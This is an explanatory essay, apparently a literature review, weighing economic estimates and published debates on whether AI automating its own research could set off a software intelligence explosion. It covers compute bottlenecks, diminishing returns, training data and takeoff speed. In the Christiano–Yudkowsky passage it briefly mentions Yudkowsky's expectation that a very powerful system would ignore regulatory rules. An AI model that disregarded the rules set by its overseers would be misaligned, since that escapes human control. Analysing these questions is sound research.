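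If 200 experiments at the old capability are just as useful, better algorithms increase both inputs to the production function together. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all. θ is then one, and the gain is r. But if only experiments near the frontier are useful, better algorithms can't increase their number, and a σ below one pushes θ towards zero.

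The argument about σ therefore also depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's factor for extrapolation is one if every test has to be full-sized and 1,000 if tests a thousandth of the size are good enough. They point out that a fixed factor does not change their conditions for an explosion. A rising factor would change them, because AI that extrapolated better could get more useful experiments out of the same chips.

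### Epoch's argument and Davidson's replies

The research group Epoch AI made the best-known argument for a compute bottleneck, using evidence from other industries. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if the figure were similar in AI research, a software-only explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

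Tom Davidson reconstructs this argument and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights puts the ceiling at roughly six times today's speed. As Davidson understands them, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's.

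He can't tell where "less than an order of magnitude" comes from, but one way to derive it is from the gain. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, the gain stays above one only until AI labour has grown by a factor of (r−1)^2.5. That factor is 5.7 if r is 3, and it reaches ten when r is about 3.5. If r is 2 or less, the gain never exceeds one. Epoch's claim therefore holds for a wide range of r, if manufacturing is a good guide and experiments don't come to need less computing power.

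Davidson disputes both. The economic estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they apply equally to any other figure, including a more optimistic one.

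Factory estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence. But if they are roughly right, raising all staff to a level some people already reach would be enough to hit Epoch's ceiling, so the ceiling seems too low for AI that could go well beyond that level.

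He then argues that researchers need experiments, and that each one takes less compute as algorithms improve. He answers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that the number the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This counts strongly against a σ near zero, which Whitfill and Wu's frontier version implies. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because AI companies were also hiring quickly, and the extra researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

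Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could think harder about which ideas to test, design tests that answer several questions, stop failing runs early and speed up the code at every level. They could also look for improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. Davidson argues that the production function assumes the scarcest input limits progress, but if there are several routes to better AI, only one of them has to be free of the bottleneck.

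For these reasons, he finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and doubts that it is below 30 times. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the ceiling is low. His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and zero. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion "despite compute bottlenecks", which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware.

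Davidson adds that within his range for ρ, compute makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That may be right about the speed of research, but the gain falls much earlier. With a ρ of −0.2, equal weights and experiments that keep needing the same amount of compute, a thousandfold increase in AI labour makes research about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times if ρ were zero. It also lowers θ from 0.5 to 0.2, so r would have to be above 5, instead of 2, to keep the gain above one. If r were below 5, research would still be very fast, but it would no longer accelerate by itself.

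### Algorithms that need scale

Compute may also affect how much a new algorithm improves efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of basic design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with innovations they couldn't test themselves, the total factor stayed below 100 at small scales.

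Most of the missing gains seem to appear only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with compute in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolating, they put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold with the compute of 2017, and that of even an early transformer at 352-fold with the compute of 2023. The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, and it also depended on scale. These two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress the study could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

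The study extrapolates far beyond the models it tested, which had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models of 2023 had thousands of times as many. The reconstruction also reaches a total of only 3,360, not 22,000. But Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the same pattern, in which some advances bring little benefit or even do harm in small models and become useful only in large ones.

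If compute had stopped growing in 2017, just after the transformer was invented, researchers would have kept the 77-fold gain but missed the later ones. Past records therefore overstate what new algorithms would achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of r based on those records are also too high, because they credit algorithms with gains that partly came from buying more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take this idea furthest in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it can't be evidence against one.

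Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the bias exists but thinks it is small, because AI companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year before. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tried the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, it would have found a gain of 2.5 times.

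How much that difference matters depends on how close the loop is to unity. In Davidson's example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, and so does an estimate of r based on it. An r of 1.7 would fall to 1.3, still above one, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at constant compute, for which they would only need to train the new algorithms at last year's scale.

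Another reply is that AI companies with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms. Because they knew they would have far more compute each year, they had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well at the next scale and little reason to perfect those that worked at the current one. How much they would find by changing their search is uncertain, but the record at small scales is encouraging. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained them with up to 10^19 operations, which is tiny by current standards. At that budget, newer model designs raised efficiency by a factor of 3.7 and newer data by a factor of 12. If the two multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years without any growth in the size of the training run.

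However, the laboratories that found those improvements had growing amounts of compute for their experiments. Epoch AI uses DeepSeek's V3 model as an example of progress with limited compute, because the company trained it with only 2.8 million chip-hours while American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. But DeepSeek could read about ideas that richer laboratories had tested. If compute stopped growing everywhere, nobody would be testing ideas at larger scales.

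Scale-dependence also affects whether small experiments can replace large ones, and the study by Gundlach and colleagues has evidence for both answers. They detected the transformer's growing advantage using only small models, by measuring how it changed with model size, so a well-designed series of small tests can reveal a benefit that a single one would miss. But the old rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, proposed in 2020, was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small, and larger experiments were needed to correct the rule.

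### What Anthropic's figures add

The lead author of that 2020 rule, Jared Kaplan, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. (Whitfill and Wu relied on such estimates, which is harmless if they were too high by the same proportion every year and misleading if the error grew.)

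These figures fit badly with the idea that algorithms improve mainly because training runs grow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling applies to most of this year's Claude models, but not all of them. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

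The figure also doesn't show that research could do without more compute, because companies use chips for more than training runs. A company could hold its final training runs at 10^26 operations while running ten times as many experiments to decide what goes into them. Tadepalli thinks something like this happened at Anthropic. If AI made its researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute as well, and he calculates that AI's own contribution then accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's experience is therefore good evidence that algorithms can advance quickly without much larger training runs, but not that they would do so in a laboratory that couldn't run more experiments.

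### When the supply of compute responds

AI can help increase the supply of compute by designing better chips and earning the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that the software, hardware and economic loops can pass unity gain together even when none of them does alone.

A simplified version replaces the eigenvalue described earlier with a sum. The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of the algorithms multiplied by the performance of each chip and the number of chips. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in AI labour leads to 0.6 per cent better algorithms, 0.3 per cent better chips and, through higher revenue, 0.2 per cent more chips. Percentage changes in multiplied quantities add up, so the original 1 per cent rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of 1.1 per cent.

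More chips also raise the ceiling in the production function, because that ceiling is proportional to compute. If σ is below one, this may be the most important effect, because AI labour would soon be plentiful and experiments scarce. Another million AI researchers would then add little, while doubling the chips could nearly double research effort. A loop limited by experiments could therefore keep accelerating if the extra research produced more compute fast enough.

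A company can quickly run more experiments by taking chips away from other work, such as serving customers, but it can do so only once. If a quarter of its chips do research, moving all the others over gives it four times as many research chips. Any further increase requires building more chips and data centres. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Chip factories also need specialised machines, whose suppliers have to expand too, and data centres need electricity. Robots and better designs might eventually shorten these delays, but construction and delivery would still take time.

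In the example with a total gain of 1.1, suppose one lucky discovery sets off a stream of further improvements. If all three loops take half a year, the stream doubles about every 3.6 years. If the software loop takes half a year but the other two take three years, it doubles about every 12 years. The software loop, with a gain of 0.6, only multiplies what the slow loops deliver by a factor of 2.5.

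## Do harder problems and scarce data cancel the gains from better AI?

More chips would allow more experiments, but they wouldn't stop the remaining problems from getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

Economists have measured this effect in older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. They found that this ratio, called research productivity, had fallen in fields as different as agriculture and computer chips. By the 2010s, doubling the density of chips on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

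In the research equation, falling research productivity means that φ is below one, so growth slows if research effort stays fixed. Whether a feedback loop can overcome that slowdown depends on how steep it is. For chips, it was not very steep. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 43 years, or 0.067 a year, while chip density doubled every two years, or 0.35 a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about five. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites similar estimates by Davidson, of about seven for computing hardware in general and five for the graphics chips that run AI. If AI software had an r of five, the loop would pass unity gain once θ exceeded 0.2. Research productivity can therefore fall for decades in a field where returns are still high enough for a gain above one.

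### Estimates of r for software

Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They fitted the research equation to past improvements in each field, measuring research effort by the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months. Their central estimate of r there was 1.4, which implies research effort doubled about every 13 months.

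| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant of these to modern AI. Its 5th-to-95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't establish that r is above one.

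Forethought adds a cruder estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. That would make r about four. But most programmers don't design new algorithms, and Forethought warns against relying on the estimate.

Forethought's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. The upper part of that range depends on two adjustments that are largely guesswork. Improvements made after the main training run, or to a model's speed, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. But past researchers had more compute every year, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

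Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates in 2025 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They first measured research effort by counting published papers, which gives more weight to productive researchers than a headcount does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The loop would pass unity gain when θ reached 0.83 with the lower estimate, or 0.53 with the higher one. The uncertainty was again large enough to include values below one.

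Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of about 1.3), and its staff grew 2.3-fold (0.85). The efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year (1.1). If each input counts in proportion to its share of research spending, about two-thirds for compute and one-third for people, research effort grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.96.

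The same spending shares give a much lower gain once compute stops growing. Ho and Whitfill model research effort as the product of labour and compute, each raised to a power, and set labour's exponent to its one-third share of spending. Doubling AI labour on a fixed stock of chips then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, so they divide their estimates by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. In the terms used here, r is unchanged but θ is only a third, so the gain is below one.

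Ho and Whitfill had to guess the spending shares, and they put compute's share between 59 and 75 per cent. Even at 59 per cent, their highest central estimate gives a gain of only 0.78, still below one. It matters more whether better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, because θ could then return to one. Dividing Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 by three would be a mistake, because Forethought has already lowered it for fixed hardware.

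Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly one. They assume efficiency, staff and research chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the growth rates cancel out. But they also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. The table shows what r would be under each estimate if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
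|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the frontier | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the figure they use) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 |

The highest value of r is almost six times the lowest, before any allowance for uncertainty about research effort.

### Effort that nobody counts

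Research effort is difficult to count because ideas move between fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and were inspired largely by computer vision. Counting only papers about language therefore leaves out some of the work behind language models. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

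Headcounts also include people who do no research. If a company's sales staff grew faster than its research staff, its headcount would overstate the growth of research effort, and r would look too low. Paper counts can mislead in the same way if researchers start publishing more without doing more research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers become more productive while science as a whole slows down. He thinks AI makes this worse because people who use the same few models end up with similar ideas.

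The work done by AI systems is missing too. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that work would raise the measured growth of research effort, which would lower r unless efficiency also grew faster.

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe the past, and an intelligence explosion would look very different. Economists designed the research equation for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. If AI labour grew manyfold within months,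 more of it would probably be wasted, lowering λ. With φ at 0.5, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that laboratories lose and repeat more work as they add compute and AI agents. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Even without these effects, r would eventually have to fall as software approached its limits, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this in its model.

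But the equation could also be too pessimistic, because it treats better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to research, and one much smarter researcher might find something that a thousand ordinary ones would miss.

Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments to resolve some of this, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a reason to doubt that such experiments will settle the matter soon. Experiments run in the next year or two would involve AI that can do only part of the research. That AI's returns would diminish as it ran out of work it could do, even if AI that could do all of the research wouldn't face the same problem.

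### Naam's argument and the choice of axes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that diminishing returns will prevent a runaway loop in the near future. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. That corresponds to a gain between 0.1 and 0.2, which would add only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress from outside inputs.

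Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, each increase in its capability speeds up research by less than the last, and faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, although METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic and guesses that AI is responsible for most of it. Smith describes a related argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

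Whether returns appear to diminish depends on how capability is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, this score rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Going from 10 to 100 units therefore adds about as many points as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as much additional effective compute. Measured by this score, returns diminish sharply. But suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles with every four points. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then make these tasks about 13 times as long, so returns measured by task length would be increasing.

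We therefore can't learn much about r from the rising cost of each point. Suppose a laboratory triples its research effort every year by tripling its spending, and the efficiency of its algorithms also triples, so r is one. Better algorithms then add about 7 points a year, and each point costs three times as much as it did a year earlier. If efficiency rose ninefold a year instead, r would be two and the laboratory would gain about 14 points a year, but the cost of a point would still triple every year.

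The gain doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because it covers the whole loop from efficiency back to efficiency. If someone squared every capability score, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency would raise capability by twice as much as before, and a 1 per cent rise in capability would raise research effort by half as much. θ, the product of these two effects, would stay the same.

Naam's figure of five to ten refers to the strength of the whole loop, so a different capability scale wouldn't by itself change it. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calibration puts the loop considerably closer to the threshold. The model's answer therefore depends heavily on the values put into it.

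The gain could also be low today because AI still does only a small part of the research. If that keeps θ at 0.125 and r is 1.2, the gain is 0.15, which is within Naam's range. If AI took over the rest of the research and θ rose to one, the gain would rise to 1.2 without the problems getting any easier. Naam's estimate is therefore stronger evidence about the loop as it works now than about a fully automated one.

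### Where better training data comes from

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, and its supply grows slowly. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is likely to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies can pay experts to write more examples, but experts may struggle to produce useful ones for AI that is already better than they are.

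In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives data an even larger role, arguing that better training data accounts for most of the gains credited to better algorithms. Patel and Han's experiments support him, at least for small models, since newer data accounts for about two-thirds of the efficiency gain they found, measured in logarithms. If the same is true of large models, estimates of r mostly describe the returns to finding, filtering and writing data. Those returns could fall quickly if good data ran out.

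Cunningham and colleagues also cite contrary research finding that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting". A better algorithm of this kind might let a model learn as much from one page as it previously did from two, which has the same effect as doubling the supply of text. If most progress is of this kind, better algorithms would relieve the shortage.

The effect on the loop depends mostly on who can produce the better data. If only human experts can, data is an outside input, and a fixed supply will eventually limit how much a better AI can contribute. If AI can produce the data, it becomes part of the loop and adds to the loop's gain.

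AI can already produce its own training data for tasks that a computer can check. A model attempts a programming problem many times, a test program runs each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a million attempts produce 10,000 correct solutions to learn from. If training then raises the success rate to one in ten, the next million attempts produce 100,000. The automatic check also provides a signal from outside the model, which Salvaggio thought a closed loop would lack.

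This can't continue indefinitely on the same problems. The number of correct solutions can rise only another tenfold before every attempt succeeds, and a model learns little from problems it can already solve. A person or another AI system has to supply harder ones. Every attempt also uses compute, so a shortage of chips partly replaces the shortage of text.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress on checkable tasks. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel notes that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. AI has overtaken most people wherever it could practice thousands of times on problems with checkable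 answers, and Patel thinks AI research allows the same kind of practice.

Chan and colleagues partly agree. AI agents can change a system, observe the result and keep the changes that speed up their own progress. But in biology, AI might have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

But some checks in AI research are slow. Finding out whether a piece of code runs faster may take seconds, while the largest training runs can take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running existing models efficiently, where checks are quick, than with redesigning models, where they are slow. Mathematics is therefore a good guide to only some parts of AI research.

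### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI improves fastest where its work is easy to check, it could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by separating narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms and so feed back into the loop, from broad capabilities, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy but don't feed back.

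As before, efficiency accelerates by itself if φ plus the strength of the loop, here the narrow one, is above one. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the condition has an extra term:

φ + strength of the narrow loop + s > 1

The extra term, s, measures how the elasticity linking efficiency to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. If this elasticity falls, s is negative.

For example, suppose φ and the narrow loop add up to 1.1, and s is −0.3. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing 26 per cent faster than at the start. But the link to broad capabilities is only half as strong as it was, so they are growing 37 per cent more slowly. The loop has passed unity gain, yet progress in the wider economy's use of AI is slowing.

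Cunningham and colleagues think s is probably close to zero for AI capability overall, because benchmark scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of compute. But benchmarks need answers that someone can mark, so the scores are weaker evidence about work with no clear right answer.

Broad effects have been slow to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But this could be because firms are slow to adopt AI, rather than because AI lacks the necessary abilities.

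Some AI research may need broad capabilities too. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI's performance in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between well-defined tasks. If so, θ could stay low even after AI can do every well-defined research task.

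Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their division is a strong simplification. Checkable work includes much of mathematics and programming, and progress there could eventually lead to progress in work that is harder to check. Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The loop could therefore pass unity gain in checkable work while progress elsewhere stayed gradual. Cybersecurity would still be exposed to the faster progress, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

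## Will weaker AI have sped up research before full automation?

If AI learns to do checkable research tasks well before the rest, people and AI will share the work of AI research for some time. The gain could then rise a little with each new system. But if AI systems add almost nothing until a late improvement makes them useful, the gain could jump from near zero to well above one.

This question is part of an older argument about "takeoff", the passage from AI that significantly affects the world to AI that transforms it. Both sides expect AI to eventually improve itself, but they disagree about how useful it will be before then.

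### The cruder version comes first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone works out how to build a very powerful AI, someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version, which would change the world almost as much. His shorter *Arguments about fast takeoff* applies the same reasoning to the research loop, arguing that a cruder AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that improves itself quickly. For example, if the AI that replaces human researchers makes research 100 times as fast, earlier systems should already have made it twice and then ten times as fast.

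Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate. He expects AI to change the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because the weaker systems already matter. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

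Christiano thinks history mostly supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, half that sum should have been enough to build a less powerful but enormously profitable AI six months earlier, and someone would have built it.

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are a slightly cruder version of human brains, but chimpanzees have almost no technology. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies select their systems for usefulness at every stage. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

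### Missing parts and thresholds

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay, and the two then debated it. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that every powerful AI will have precursors, but Yudkowsky denies that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. He points out that an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only an hour. He adds that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

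Bitcoin is a weak example because people want to use the currency that others use, so a nearly identical rival can fail for reasons unrelated to its technology. Human evolution is a better example. Yudkowsky argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it got from chimpanzee-like brains to human ones with relatively few genetic changes. Some small changes to a mind must therefore bring a wide range of new abilities all at once, and AI developers might come across such a change.

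In AI research, the missing part might be something like the ability to notice one's own mistakes. An AI agent that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, but can't tell when it has gone wrong, may produce little that a laboratory can trust. Fixing that weakness would make all its other skills useful at once.

Yudkowsky also objects that Christiano ignores thresholds. He says that even in simple models of self-improvement, there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Such a gap does appear in the long run, but it opens slowly in the earlier example of two laboratories with steadily growing outside inputs. If their gains are 0.999 and 1.001, their efficiency is growing at 3.67 and 3.72 a year after eight years. One laboratory grows twice as fast as the other only after about 23 years, and by then both are doubling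 their efficiency every day or two.

Passing unity gain therefore doesn't cause a jump by itself, but adding a missing part could, because it might raise the gain from 0.3 to 1.5 in one step.

### When AI overtakes the researchers

Christiano's main argument in the debate concerned the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. Suppose that people produce 100 units of progress a year and AI produces one, but AI's contribution doubles every year. After seven years, AI overtakes people by producing 128 units. Total annual progress grows by 1 per cent in the first of those years and by 39 per cent in the last. The pace changes a lot, but over several years.

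Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the whole field of AI research at some point, then perhaps to double it again after six months, and again three months after that. He argues that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. He sees no reason to expect AI to be doubling its abilities every few seconds when it overtakes people, which would require it to have been almost useless a minute earlier.

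Yudkowsky asked whether this prediction would fail if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano answered that his prediction was about the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers always dominated.

They also disagreed about measuring AI progress. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could put it on a graph. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency as defined here. Yudkowsky said that would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

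The debate produced few testable differences. Yudkowsky thought that regulation would keep AI from raising economic output much until a very powerful system ignored the rules, so he didn't expect a warning in the economic figures. Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on "literally anything else but that", although he also said that he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated.

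AI companies now report that AI speeds up their research, although people still do part of it. This supports Christiano's claim that weaker systems are useful, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who also expected impressive products to come first. The component he considers decisive could still be missing.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Christiano's argument doesn't include an estimate of how much a slightly worse AI would help. Davidson tried to estimate this for the funder Open Philanthropy in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) has a recording of his talk on the draft from March of that year.

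The model divides all cognitive work into tasks and weights each one by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI capability rises continuously as developers use more training compute and better algorithms, so AI can do a growing share of the tasks. Some of these tasks are research, so each new system speeds up work on the next.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* mainly measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI. If AI could do half of all tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy, it wouldn't count as able to automate half of them.

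Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the model's main result, which is that this takes about three years and that significantly superhuman AI follows less than a year later. The post describes such progress as continuous but steep, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest.

Davidson also compared his expectations with Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, using the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are three, four and two. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that every ratio would be about two. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four, and thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance of one above eight. For the five doublings after 1913, he found ratios below two.

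The report also describes a trade-off between how early and how abruptly human-level AI arrives. For a given difficulty of building it, less help from weaker systems means that it arrives later but with less warning. Forecasting an arrival that is both very early and very abrupt therefore requires some other reason to think that human-level AI is easy to build.

Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously, so his model can't show whether adding a missing part would make capability jump. The model adds to Christiano's argument an estimate that partial automation lasts three years. That is short enough that takeoff could happen faster than most institutions can respond, even with many useful precursors.

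### The last tasks

How much partial automation speeds up research depends on how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Suppose research consists of 100 equally long tasks, and every project needs all of them, so none can replace another. If AI learns to do 50 of them, and AI labour is so abundant that they take no time, human researchers can spend all their time on the other 50, and research becomes twice as fast. If AI can do 90 tasks, research becomes 10 times as fast, and if it can do 99, 100 times. The speedup is one divided by the share of tasks that people still do.

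Hard-to-automate tasks therefore keep the early speedup modest, since AI that can do a fifth of the tasks makes research only 25 per cent faster. They also make late progress powerful, so going from 90 to 99 automated tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first 50 did.

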